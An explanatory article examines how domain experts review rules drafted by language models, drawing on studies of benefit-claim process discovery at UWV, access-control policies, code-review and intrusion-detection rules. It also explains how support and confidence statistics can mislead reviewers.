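# Expert Review of Rules Proposed by Language Models: When It Catches Errors and When It Rubber-Stamps

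## What does an expert do when reviewing rules a model has proposed?

A rule is an explicit statement of what must, may or normally does happen under given conditions, and it applies to many cases. "A payment goes out only after someone has ordered it" is a rule. Paying a particular claimant is a decision, which may or may not follow the rule. Benefit agencies use rules to process claims, security teams use them to decide which network events should raise an alarm, and software teams use them to judge whether new code may enter a product. Writing such rules by hand takes a lot of time and expertise, and organisations have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write the first draft.

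A proposed rule is one that a language model has drafted and that has no effect until someone approves it. The reviewer, an expert in the relevant field, accepts, changes or rejects the rule. Review covers that decision and any checking the expert does beforehand. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, lists this arrangement as "Model as Author", in which the model drafts a rule, software checks the draft, and a person adopts it.

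Review of model-proposed rules occurs in quite different fields. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a workflow in which a model turns Article 6 of the GDPR, the European data-protection law, into if-then rules for experts to check; some of the drafts changed the scope of key terms. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes an industrial system that drafts rules from the comments programmers leave on each other's code and tests each draft before deployment. In network security, *RuleGenie* (Shukla, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to compare detection rules and recommend which to keep and which to merge, and analysts judge the recommendations. In *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026), a system that interviews investors about their preferences, a developer sees each rule mined from survey data as one plain-English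 sentence and accepts, drops or edits it.

In *What Should an LLM Know?*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) had a language model write rules about how to configure software and similar systems. They e-mailed the rules to nine specialists, who marked each one valid, in need of modification, invalid or unsure. One proposed rule for the database PostgreSQL was to keep full-page writes on when fsync (the setting that forces data onto the disk) is off, to reduce the risk of corrupted pages. The specialist rejected it because keeping full-page writes on makes no sense as a safeguard when fsync is already off. Another proposed rule was that more changes to a project's requirements raise its cost and its team's idle time. One specialist qualified it, because small changes that a team can easily adopt don't have these effects. A second specialist, reviewing the same draft independently, marked it valid.

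The nine specialists marked 47 of the 61 drafts valid, 8 for modification, 1 invalid and 5 unsure. Rubber-stamping means approving in a way that hardly depends on whether the rule is right. A reviewer who spends an hour reading every line is still rubber-stamping if they would have approved a wrong rule just the same. Srinivasan and Menzies write that their specialists filtered out flawed assumptions "rather than rubber-stamping model beliefs", and the specialists' reasoned objections are some evidence for that. The 77% approval rate is no evidence either way, because it could come from careful experts reading mostly good drafts or from careless experts reading drafts of any quality.

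Telling the two apart requires knowing which drafts were wrong, which the study did not establish. It measured instead how well the resulting configurations performed. Those guided by reviewed rules reached the top statistical group on seven of eight tasks, but so did the output of a simple optimiser that uses no model and no rules. A draft may also not have a single correct verdict. Two specialists reviewed the same eight drafts, and their tallies imply that they gave different verdicts on at least three.

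### Approving a rule and approving a decision

A clerk who approves a wrong rule can cause many more errors than one who wrongly approves a single claim, because the mistake is repeated in every case the rule covers. That includes future cases, and possibly nobody will look at any of them again. One claims file at UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, holds 144,046 cases. If a rule applied to all of them and was wrong in 1% of them, approving it would produce about 1,440 errors. Those errors would also tend in the same direction, whereas the mistakes of many different clerks might partly cancel out.

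By contrast, a rule is fixed, so someone can read it before it is used, run it over past cases to see which ones it would change, and repair it. Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, give an example of this advantage and its limits. They had a model write text patterns to find personal information in court decisions that were to be anonymised. One pattern, meant for quantities, also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. In the texts used for checking during development, it had matched only twice, correctly both times, so its measured precision was 100%. On the final test texts, the quantity category scored 5.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of matches that are right with the share of items the patterns find.

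The researchers inspected the patterns, found the problem and told the model in one sentence never to match numbers of that shape. After a 92-second repair round, the score was 35.6. In the same round they gave one sentence of feedback on each of two other faulty patterns, and those categories gained 3.4 and 0.6 points, while a category that nobody had criticised lost 2.7. Since repeated runs of the system can differ by about 3 points either way, only the repair of the quantity pattern clearly worked. Still, a person caught an error in a pattern that had scored full marks on past cases and could explain it in one sentence, which is hard to imagine doing with a wrong decision inside a neural network.

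Other systems test a proposed rule on past cases before a person decides whether to accept it. *Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system with a version for invoice processing. An expert explains in ordinary words what went wrong with an invoice, and a model drafts a correction rule. Software then checks that the draft has the right format, applies to the invoice in question, and does not apply to the other invoices in a sample. If the draft applies too broadly, the model narrows its conditions and the software tests it again, up to three times. If it still applies too broadly, the expert receives it with a warning. A person must approve every rule before it takes effect.

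Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues claim that this loop "guarantees rule correctness before human approval", which is too strong. The software's checks establish where a rule applies, but not whether it does the right thing there. The expert has to judge that, and the researchers report no measurement of how well experts do it.

An official reviewing a single claim can see the name, dates and amount on the screen, along with the facts that make the case unusual, but an official reviewing a rule must supply the cases from memory or imagination. The specialist who qualified the rule about changing requirements did so after thinking of a kind of change that it did not fit. If no such exception comes to mind, a rule that is too broad seems sensible.

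### The workflow built with UWV

Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, describe such a review from beginning to end. They built their tool with UWV, which administers unemployment and disability benefits in the Netherlands and employs one of the four authors.

In process discovery, an algorithm takes an organisation's event log, the computer record of which steps happened in each case and in what order, and draws a flowchart of how the organisation works. Logs are incomplete and full of oddities, so the flowchart may allow sequences of steps that nobody there would accept. The people who run the process usually know which sequences are wrong, but they explain this in ordinary sentences, so the language model translates what they say into the formal constraints the algorithm needs.

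The expert begins by typing a description of the process into a chat window. Software adds this text to a longer prompt containing instructions, worked examples, the exact list of activity names from the log and any rules the expert has already chosen. Under the instructions, the model should first look for ambiguities and return questions if it finds any. Once the expert has answered, the model returns only a list of constraints in a fixed machine-readable format. The instructions forbid explanations, so the expert does not see why the model wrote a given rule or which sentence of the description it came from.

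Each constraint fills in one of eight templates. Some limit how often an activity occurs in a case, and the rest relate two activities to each other. Two examples from the UWV study:

- *Precedence(Payment Order, Execute Payment)*: the agency makes a payment only if it has ordered one earlier in the same case.
- *Response(Unblock Claim 3, Execute Payment)*: whenever the agency lifts the third kind of block on a claim, a payment must follow at some later point.

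The templates *Precedence* and *Response* are easy to mix up because both put one activity before another, but the difference matters a lot for payment orders. *Precedence* forbids a payment without an order but allows an order that never leads to a payment. *Response* requires every order to lead to a payment but allows a payment without an order.

Software next checks that each rule's template exists, that the right number of activities is filled in, and that each activity name occurs in the log. If a check fails, the software sends an error message to the model, which produces a corrected list without involving the expert. A well-formed but false rule passes these checks. The software then computes two statistics from the log for each rule: support, the share of all recorded cases in which the rule applies and holds, and rule confidence, the share of the cases it applies to in which it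 holds. The expert sees the rules and their statistics next to a column of checkboxes, ticks the ones to keep and presses a button marked "Run Discovery".

The approved rules then limit which flowcharts the discovery algorithm, IMr, can build. IMr divides the activities into two groups, then divides each group again, and so on. At every division it considers the possible arrangements (one group after the other, one or the other, both side by side, or a loop) and rejects those that would inevitably allow a breach of an approved rule. From the rest, it picks the one that fits the log best. The agency can use the resulting flowchart to check and improve its work, but the rules do not themselves determine whether anyone is paid or refused.

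The expert then studies the diagram and writes down what is wrong with it, and the model drafts constraints from this criticism. The new prompt also includes the rules already approved, so the model also drafts the next batch from any rule the expert approved by mistake.

### How many wrong rules reach the expert

Before the UWV case, Norouzifar and colleagues tested how accurately models translate sentences into constraints. They wrote 31 constraints for three real processes: loan applications at a bank, farm subsidies, and UWV's claims. For each constraint, they wrote three sentences with the same meaning but different wording, for a total of 93. They gave seven models the sentences both one at a time and in paragraphs of ten or eleven, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They removed the instruction to ask questions, so the models had to answer without clarification.

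The researchers then compared the output with the constraints they had meant. Recall is the share of intended constraints that the model produced. Precision is the share of the model's constraints that were intended ones. With worked examples in the prompt, the results were these:

| Model | Recall, single sentences | Precision, single sentences | Recall, paragraphs | Precision, paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
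| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

All seven models date from the first half of 2025. A current model, in late 2026, would very likely do better on the same sentences, so the figures are best read as describing what a reviewer faced then.

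The best recall was 0.98 and the best precision 0.89, but no model reached both in the same setting. At a precision of 0.89, about one proposed rule in nine is unintended. Working from paragraphs, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have given a reviewer roughly 88 of the 93 intended constraints and about 11 unintended ones. Working from single sentences, it would have given about 91 intended constraints and nearly 30 unintended ones, a quarter of the list. Single sentences may well still be the better choice, since an expert can at least see a superfluous rule on the list.

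These counts probably overstate the number of real errors. The researchers scored each constraint by whether it matched their own key, but a constraint missing from the key may still be true, or may only repeat part of another. The scores therefore don't show how many of the unintended constraints would have done harm. The format check would not have stopped them, though. For o3, the rate of format errors was zero in every setting, so all of its unintended constraints were well formed and would have reached the expert in the real workflow.

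A smaller test restored the instruction to ask questions and used twelve deliberately vague sentences. One limited "receiving an objection" to a single occurrence, although the UWV log has two kinds of objection. Another mentioned an activity that is not in the log. The o3 model handled nearly all twelve well, returning either a fitting question or no rules. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and GPT-4.1 nano consistently returned constraints as though the sentences were clear. This is a problem for the reviewer because a guess about which objection the expert meant appears on the list in the same format as every other rule, with statistics attached.

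### The claims case

For the case study at UWV, Norouzifar and colleagues chose o3 and the log of one claim-handling process, which covers 144,046 cases, 16 activities and about 1.3 million events. They had already worked with UWV's experts to draw a reference flowchart of how the process should run. They then asked an expert to describe the process without looking at any flowchart the algorithm had produced.

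The expert's one-paragraph description explained that the agency can block a claim for initial problems that someone must correct, for ineligibility, or for missing details such as a wrong bank account number. The expert wrote that each of these three kinds of block had its own step for lifting it.

The model returned six questions, and some of them exposed real mistakes in the description. One asked whether the step Unblock Claim 2 should exist, since the log contained no such activity. The expert replied that it did not exist and that the description was inaccurate. Another asked where each of the log's two kinds of objection belonged, since the description did not clearly distinguish them, and the expert clarified this. The description also mentioned one to three payments per accepted claim, which the templates cannot express because they offer only "at least one" and "at most one". The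 model suggested simplifying this to "at least one" and the expert agreed, knowing from the start that this rule would be looser than the process.

This exchange is perhaps the most attractive part of the workflow. The questions made the expert check the description before there was any rule to approve, whereas we usually think of the expert as checking the model.

The model then produced eighteen constraints. They look sensible, but a close reading turns up things to query. None of them mentions the second kind of objection, although the expert had answered a question about it. A rule that such an objection comes only after a block for ineligibility would have fitted one of the templates. One constraint requires a payment after every acceptance. The expert had approved that simplification, but had also said that a claim blocked for missing details after acceptance may end there, still blocked.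 If no payment was made before the block, that claim breaks the rule even though it follows the process the expert described.

With the eighteen rules, the algorithm drew a flowchart hardly better than the one it had drawn without any. It still allowed the first kind of block on claims that the agency rejects, although that kind belongs to claims the agency goes on to accept. Norouzifar and colleagues say the rules had little effect because much of what the expert had described was already plain from the log, and IMr cannot enforce some of the rest.

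The researchers showed this flowchart to the expert and asked what was wrong with it. The expert said that the first kind of block must never occur on a rejected claim, and that withdrawal and repayment must not happen more than once, although a loop in the diagram allowed it. A payment must also follow a payment order, and nobody can object before there has been an order. The model drafted six new constraints from this criticism and returned them with the earlier eighteen. The expert confirmed that the next flowchart was closer to the real process, and it was also closer to the reference. To correct the one remaining fault, the expert said that at least one payment must follow after the third kind of block is lifted. That became the *Response* rule quoted above, and it improved the flowchart again.

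Two of the six new constraints already follow from the first eighteen. The earlier list required that a claim with the first kind of block go on to correction, unblocking and acceptance, and that no claim end up both accepted and rejected, so such a claim cannot end in rejection. An expert reading the list could have correctly concluded that the rules covered this point. But the algorithm had not enforced the combination, and only the flowchart made that visible. The limit on withdrawals and repayments is different because the original description did not include it. The expert seems to have thought of it when a diagram showed withdrawals and repayments incorrectly.

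So the expert contributed most when looking at what the rules led to. With only one expert and one process, it is hard to say how far this generalises, particularly as the second round also benefited from everything learned in the first. Even at the end, approval did not mean the flowcharts were correct. Every flowchart the algorithm drew still let a claim skip the first kind of block but go through the step that lifts it, which broke a rule that had been on the list from the beginning.

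The study does not show how good the expert was at using the checkboxes to catch wrong rules, because Norouzifar and colleagues did not measure the catch rate, the share of wrong rules that a reviewer rejects or corrects. They do not report which rules the expert unticked, if any, and all eighteen constraints from the first list reappear in the second. They also did not insert rules they knew to be wrong to see whether the expert would notice.

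One reason to want that number is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough or despite contrary evidence. It takes two forms, both possible in the UWV workflow. A reviewer could tick a wrong rule because the model proposed it, or fail to notice that a rule is missing, such as the one about the second kind of objection, because nothing on the list pointed to it.

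## What goes wrong in proposed rules, and which errors can a reviewer see?

A missing rule is one of several kinds of error a model can make when it proposes rules. These errors differ a lot in what a reviewer needs in order to notice them, and this difference matters more for judging a review than what caused the errors.

Suppose a hospital has a policy that nurses may view a patient's medication list while the patient is on their ward, and that they may not change prescriptions. A model that turns this policy into rules for the hospital's computers can go wrong in at least six ways:

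| Error | Example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid form | A permission that names no user | Software that checks the format |
| Wrong term or scope | Nurses may view the patient's whole record | Comparing the rule with the policy |
| Missing or added condition | Nurses may view the list at any time, or only with a doctor's approval | Reading the policy closely |
| Too broad to use | An alarm for misuse goes off whenever a nurse opens a medication list | Running the rule on past cases |
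| Conflict between rules | One rule lets senior nurses change prescriptions, another forbids it to all nurses | Checking all the rules together |
| Rule never proposed | No rule about prescriptions | Nothing on the screen shows it |

### Valid form and wrong meaning

Errors of form hardly need a human reviewer. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model translated 714 sentences about a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system into access rules, which determine who may do what with which data. When the model wrote freely, software could not process 32 of the outputs. Some contained a duty that named no action, and others gave a permission to a document instead of a person. When a fixed template constrained the model as it wrote, all 714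 outputs were valid, but the share that exactly matched the reference rules rose only from 44.1% to 44.5%.

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a very small scale. A model translating legal statements into code invented a function called ValidLicenseQ, and the researchers noticed at once because the code would not run. Three other translations ran and looked plausible but had the wrong meaning, and the researchers discovered those errors only while preparing the paper.

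Habib and colleagues measured how many errors a check of form misses. They took 120 correct access rules and, in each, replaced the data that the rule covers with something broader, such as the patient's whole record instead of the medical ID number. They had built these errors for *Text2NGAC* (2026), an earlier system whose tests check only whether the set of rules is well formed. Those tests found 11 of the 120 errors (9.2%). The researchers then had software write each rule out as an English sentence and a language model compare that sentence with the one the rule came from. This method found 109 errors (90.8%) and raised a false alarm on 2.3% of correct permissions.

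The comparison shows that the information needed to catch the errors is in the source sentence, and almost none of it is in the rule's form. Because a model made the comparison, the result doesn't measure how many errors a person would catch.

*Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from safety regulations. A pressure limit of 70 megapascals becomes 75 megapascals, or 70 bar, which is a tenth of the original pressure. A requirement for stationary storage becomes one for all storage systems, and "shall" becomes "should". A reviewer can spot any of these errors by comparing the rule with the regulation, but without the regulation has no reason to think that 75 is less likely than 70.

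A dropped condition is harder to find, even with the source at hand, because everything still in the rule is also in the source. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a requirement that applies only above 50 megapascals loses that limit and so always applies. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a system for turning policy documents into rules, lists dropped qualifiers among the recurrent failures. It also lists rules with the wrong scope, which occur when the words that limit a rule appear elsewhere in the document.

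In the access-control study, the model made real errors on 31 of the 714 sentences. The comparison and a few simple software checks together found 26 of them, including all seven cases in which a duty had the wrong trigger, but only one of the four dropped conditions. The researchers had also tested the comparison on 650 inserted errors of six kinds, and it found 94.6% of them. Dropped conditions were not among the six kinds, so that figure probably overstates how well the comparison finds real errors.

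The comparison fails here because the model is asked whether the source sentence states the rule. If the sentence lets students register until a deadline and the rule is only that students can register, the model may wrongly answer "yes." A human reviewer who checks each rule on a list for support in the source could easily make the same mistake. To find the missing deadline, they would have to start from the source and look for each of its qualifying phrases in the rule.

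Noticing that a rule has lost one of the law's exceptions or distinctions takes a reviewer who knows which phrases matter. In the GDPR workflow of *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?*, legal experts check the if-then rules for such losses, while specialists in the formal language check the encoded version.

### Clauses that the source does not contain

Reviewers can read an added condition, so it should be easier to find than a missing one, but models add many conditions, and many of them sound sensible. The best evidence comes from Kleene, a code-review system that the Japanese property-technology company GA technologies built and uses (*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*).

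Kleene's rules come from review threads, each made up of a programmer's comment on a colleague's code and any replies. A language model first discards threads that seem too specific, not valuable enough or repetitive. A model then reviews the original code up to three times without seeing the human comment. If it never raises the same issue, the system drafts a rule from the comment, because the comment apparently contains something the model would not have thought of.

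The draft must then pass two tests. A reviewing model given the rule must comment on the original code and on an invented example. The system makes the draft more specific if it fails on the original code and more general if it fails on the invented example. It keeps the most general wording that passes both tests.

These tests are poor at catching added clauses. The system invents the second example from the rule's text alone, so a clause with no basis in the thread can shape the example that tests it. Neither test includes code on which the rule should produce no comment.

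The researchers traced 12 of the rules back to their threads. They examined the 56 clauses that Kleene's later comments had cited as a reason:

- 2 clauses were explicit in a source thread.
- 38 had a matching passage but added further conditions or steps.
- 16 had no matching passage that anyone could find.

All 12 rules had at least one clause that went beyond its source. A model sorted the clauses, and one of the researchers then checked each rule and agreed on 11 of the 12. The sample is small, and the researchers did not draw it from all the rules. They also counted only clauses that comments had cited, so the rules as a whole may be more faithful than 2 in 56 suggests.

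One of these rules began with a programmer's suggestion to set a minimum and maximum number of IDs in a request to an API, the interface through which one program calls another. The rule kept that instruction and added that, without an upper limit, the database queries, loops and outside calls that grow with the number of items would use up resources, slow the response and make denial of service possible. The researchers found nothing in the thread that corresponded to this added reason.

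Two months later, in another branch of the code, a programmer added an error notification inside a loop that ran once per record. Kleene commented on this change and cited the added reason, because the notification made an outside call for every record. The records show a later change to the code. The programmer who wrote the original comment had asked for two settings in an API definition and had not mentioned loops or notifications.

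The reason is good engineering, so a reviewer would probably let it through. But anyone who approved the rule as a record of a colleague's request would also have approved a much wider rule about loops.

That wider rule may be worth having. The researchers ran a small test of whether such additions help. They constructed 20 code changes around five rules and had a model review each change three times: with no guidance, with the unedited source thread and with the extracted rule. Ten of the changes contained a problem that the model should report. It reported 3 of them with no guidance, 8 with the thread and 10 with the rule. The two reviews that fell short with the thread described the underlying problem but left out a required detail. The difference between the thread and the rule is small enough that it could be due to chance.

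Five other changes fell under an exception written into the rule, so the model should have let them pass. It asked for a forbidden change in four of the five when given the thread and in two when given the rule. This is weak evidence that an added exception can prevent needless complaints. However, in two of the exception cases the researchers could not confirm the right answer from the code alone and took it from the rule, which gives the rule an advantage. On the five changes that did not meet the rule's conditions, the model made two forbidden requests with the thread and two with the rule.

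So a reviewer who finds that a clause has no source still has to decide whether to keep it, judging it on its merits as they would a new proposal from the model. To do that, they need to know which clauses are new, but the finished rule doesn't show which clauses a colleague requested and which the model added.

### Ten security experts and rules that are too broad

A rule can be faithful to everything the model was given and still be useless because it applies to ordinary cases as well as the ones that matter. This problem is familiar in network security, where an intrusion-detection rule describes traffic that should raise an alarm. If harmless traffic also fits the description, the rule overwhelms analysts with false alarms.

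In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied how security specialists judge such rules when models write them. They had 27 open models write rules for Snort, a widely used detection program, from descriptions of a network and its vulnerabilities. Snort accepted 1,863 of the 2,871 drafts. For more than half of the accepted rules, the model had first corrected at least one error returned by software.

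The human part of the study used rules from DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open model from early 2025, after the researchers removed those with easily detected fabrications. They invited 137 people and analysed the answers of 10, four of whom had only one year of experience. Participants saw each rule next to the network's layout and vulnerabilities. They judged whether the rule was correct for that network, rated their confidence and, if they rejected it, estimated how much effort it would take to fix. They also said whether they would deploy the rule unchanged.

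Di Filippo and colleagues report 37.5% positive assessments and say that participants refused to deploy the rules more than 70% of the time. If both figures came from one question, refusals would be 62.5%. They more likely come from two questions, since an expert can consider a rule correct and still not want to use it unchanged. The researchers do not reconcile the figures, and elsewhere they blur the distinction between correctness and willingness to use a rule by defining correctness as fitness for adoption. The 37.5% would fit 15 positive answers out of 40, from ten people judging four rules each. In that case it is a share of judgments, although the researchers call it a share of rules.

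In their abstract, the researchers report "logic hallucinations" in 12% of cases. This figure is easy to misread as the share of rules with faulty logic, which they don't report. It seems to refer to the 12.91% of rules in which software found an IP address that did not exist in the network or a reference to an unrelated vulnerability. That was the rate when the model also received example attack code; without it, the rate was 2.81%. Software can find such inventions by comparing the rule with a list, and the researchers tried to remove them before the experts saw the rules.

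The experts' reasons for rejecting rules are more informative than the percentages, and will probably still be useful after the model that wrote the rules is replaced. Some experts found a wrong term by comparing the rule with the material on the screen. One rule monitored port 22, although the program in question ran on port 2222. Another detected file-sharing traffic, but its alarm message described an attack on remote logins.

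Experts repeatedly complained that the rules were too general. One wrote that a rule searched for a sequence of bytes that could occur in many ordinary file transfers. Another thought that a rule appeared correct but might raise an alarm whenever a single computer sent a web server many harmless requests. The screen didn't help much with this problem because it showed no recorded traffic. One participant asked for a way to measure a rule's performance on samples of recorded attacks. Another was unsure where the text that a rule searched for had come from, which is what the Kleene audit checked for each clause.

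Reviewers who rejected a rule rated the effort of repairing it 4.25 out of 5 on average. One said that an engineer would have to research the vulnerability from scratch before repairing the rule, in which case the draft saves no work.

Like the approvals in Srinivasan and Menzies's study, these refusals don't show that the review worked, because neither study had an answer key. The four participants with at least three years of experience gave 11 negative verdicts out of 16. They may have noticed more errors, or they may just have been stricter.

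### Conflicts and missing rules

Two rules can each look right and still contradict each other. A reviewer who reads the rules one at a time will have trouble noticing the contradiction, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of rules. The eighteen constraints from the first round at UWV form 153 pairs, and a set of 200 rules forms 19,900.

Software is good at finding rules that conflict. The tests in *Text2NGAC* check whether any group of users is both allowed and forbidden to perform the same action on the same data. An Amazon Web Services documentation page, *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinitionQualityReport*, describes a report that lists which rules in a set may conflict. In both cases, someone still has to decide which rule, if either, is wrong.

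Two rules that seem to conflict may only be a rule and its exception, such as "students can register" and "students cannot register after registration closes". Habib and colleagues therefore treat a conflict as an error if both rules have the same condition, and only as a warning if the conditions differ. If the model drops "after registration closes" from the second rule, it contradicts the first, so checking the whole set of rules can expose a lost condition that a comparison with the source might miss.

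Rules that the model never proposed are the hardest to find. If there is a source document, software can search it for sentences that produced no rule, which is another of the tests in *Text2NGAC*. But this test can miss a sentence that produced some output but lost its main point. In 18 of the 31 real errors in the access-control study, the source stated a permission or a duty and the model recorded only that one thing contains another. For example, one sentence says that a health worker is presented with a list of conflicting appointments, which gives the worker permission to view the list. If the model records only that the system contains the list, the sentence counts as covered, and the reviewer has no faulty permission to compare with it. To find these errors, Habib and colleagues wrote checks that search the source for words such as "may", "must" and "is presented with", and the checks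 caught 17 of the 18.

Often there is no source document, because the knowledge is in the experts' heads. An early study, *Large language models for generating rules, yay or nay?* (Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), shows what can be missing in that situation. It compared rules from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those that clinicians had written for a system that monitored COVID-19 patients remotely. The models received the system's purpose, the three classes for sorting patients (green, amber and red) and one example from fraud detection. The clinicians had written 41 rule sets, while over repeated runs GPT-3.5 produced three or four and GPT-4 between two and four.

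The counts exaggerate the gap, since one of GPT-4's rule sets could combine many conditions. Comparing the symptoms is more informative. Both models left out muscle pain, diarrhoea and a runny nose, and the clinicians had included all three.

The rules the models did write also differed from the clinicians'. For GPT-4, the researchers counted 7 matches, 16 different thresholds, 18 different operators and 43 extra conditions, which were also the most frequent difference for GPT-3.5. Extra conditions can do harm in a monitoring system, because a rule that requires a fever and something else will miss a patient who has only the fever.

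A current model would very likely return a longer and better list, but that list would look complete to a busy clinician who saw fever, cough and fatigue on it. Sivasothy and colleagues could name the missing symptoms only because clinicians had already written their own rules without a model, and a model's draft is supposed to save clinicians that work.

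## What do support and confidence tell a reviewer, and what do they hide?

One of the security specialists who judged model-written Snort rules asked for a way to measure a rule's performance on recorded attacks. The expert at UWV saw similar measures, support and rule confidence, next to each proposed rule. A reviewer can use these numbers to spot a rule that is too broad or plainly false, even if it reads well. The numbers are easy to misread, but simple enough to calculate by hand.

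### Two formulas and five cases

A case activates a rule if the rule's condition occurs in it. For the rule that every payment order must lead to a payment, the activating cases are those with a payment order. Each of them then either satisfies the rule or violates it. Norouzifar and colleagues define the two statistics as follows:

- Support = cases that satisfy the rule ÷ all cases in the log
- Rule confidence = cases that satisfy the rule ÷ cases that activate it

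They illustrate the formulas with a small log from a claim-handling process:

| Case | Steps, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Created, documents checked, history checked, rejected |
| 2 | Created, history checked, documents checked, accepted |
| 3 | Created, cancelled |
| 4 | Created, cancelled |
| 5 | Cancelled |

One of their rules allows a cancellation only if someone created the application earlier. Cases 3, 4 and 5 activate it, and cases 3 and 4 satisfy it, so its support is 2/5 and its confidence is 2/3. Another rule forbids a history check after a document check. Cases 1 and 2 activate it, but only case 2 satisfies it, so its support is 1/5 and its confidence is 1/2.

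The last rule requires a history check at some point after an application is created. Four cases activate it (1 to 4) and two satisfy it (1 and 2), so its support is 2/5 and its confidence is 2/4, or 50%. Norouzifar and colleagues print 2/5 for both. The confidence is a slip, because 2/5 is the rule's support and their confidences for the other two rules follow the formula. The slip is harmless in an example, but a reviewer who saw only "confidence 0.4" on a screen could not notice it without the counts, two out of four.

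Support combines how often a rule applies and how often it holds into one number. A support of 0.4 could belong to a rule that applies to every case and fails in 60% of them, or to one that applies to 40% of cases and never fails. Rules about rare events always have low support, however reliable they are. If the agency used its third kind of block on one claim in a hundred, no rule that starts from that block could have support above 0.01.

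### Cases to which the rule doesn't apply

Nobody created an application in case 5, so the rule about history checks does not apply to it. In formal logic, however, an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, so case 5 counts as satisfying the rule. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

One of Norouzifar and colleagues' definitions counts a case as satisfying a rule unless the case explicitly violates it. This raises the history-check rule's support from 2/5 to 3/5. But they cannot have used this definition for their statistics, because four cases would then satisfy the cancellation rule while only three activate it, making its confidence 4/3, or 133%.

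The difference can be large when the rule's condition is rare. Suppose that 10 cases out of 10,000 activate a rule and all 10 violate it. Its support is zero if only activating cases are included, and 99.9% if the other 9,990 are counted as satisfying it.

Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications*, avoid the problem by separating three outcomes: satisfied, violated and unaffected. If nothing in the data activates a rule, they leave its confidence undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Norouzifar and colleagues instead set the denominator to at least 1, so a rule that never applied gets a confidence of 0, the same as a rule that failed every time. Rules that never apply should be rare in the UWV tool, because software has already checked that every activity in a rule occurs in the log, but they can appear when someone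 tests a rule on a smaller set of cases.

The names of these statistics are not used consistently either. They come from association-rule mining, which began as a way to find products that shoppers buy together. In that field, the support of "if A, then B" is usually the share of all records that contain both A and B, and its confidence is the share of records with A that also contain B. These definitions agree with Norouzifar and colleagues' formulas if only activating cases can satisfy a rule. But "support" sometimes means the share of records that contain A, as Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) warn in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*.

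Researchers who study processes have used the words in other ways. In *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020), support is the share of activations that satisfy the rule, which is close to what others call confidence. Confidence is that figure multiplied by the share of cases with at least one activation. Cecconi and colleagues count steps instead of cases. They work out what share of each case's steps activates the rule and average this over the cases, so one step weighs more in a short case than in a long one. For the history-check rule and the same five cases, the results are:

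| Way of counting | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Norouzifar and colleagues' formulas | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| The same formulas, with case 5 counted as satisfying | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Cecconi and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.33 |

None of these is wrong, but a reviewer needs to know which one is on the screen. That isn't entirely clear even at UWV, because a separate program called Janus does the tool's calculations, and the paper doesn't show that Janus uses the printed formulas.

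Averages over a list of rules can mislead too. In an example from Cecconi and colleagues, events activate one rule 100 times and satisfy it every time, and activate another twice and satisfy it once. The average confidence of the two rules is 75%, which sounds poor, although only one of the 102 activations was a violation.

### Three out of three and 2,000 out of 2,000

A rule that held in 3 cases out of 3 has a confidence of 1.0, and so does a rule that held in 2,000 out of 2,000. What differs is how high the true violation rate could still be. If a rule fails in a share *v* of all cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent cases is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *v* at which this chance drops to 5%:

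*v* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For three cases the bound is about 63%, so a rule that fails more often than it holds could still have produced the perfect score. For 2,000 cases the bound is about 0.15%. With more than about 30 cases and no violations, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

The text pattern in Kovács and colleagues' study that confused quantities with case numbers had matched correctly twice out of two times during development. Its upper bound was 78%, so the later collapse was well within what the evidence allowed. The history-check rule, with two satisfying cases out of four, has a 95% interval for its true confidence of roughly 7% to 93%. (Confidence intervals have nothing to do with rule confidence except the word, and Hämäläinen and Webb include both in a glossary of terms that people confuse.)

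These bounds assume the cases are independent and come from the same process the rule will govern. If all 2,000 came from one office in the month before a change in the law, the 0.15% bound is far too low.

In a log as large as UWV's, chance is hardly a concern for rules about common steps, but even tiny differences are almost always statistically significant. The reviewer then has to judge whether a difference is large enough to matter, because a significance test can't show that.

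### When the conclusion is nearly always true

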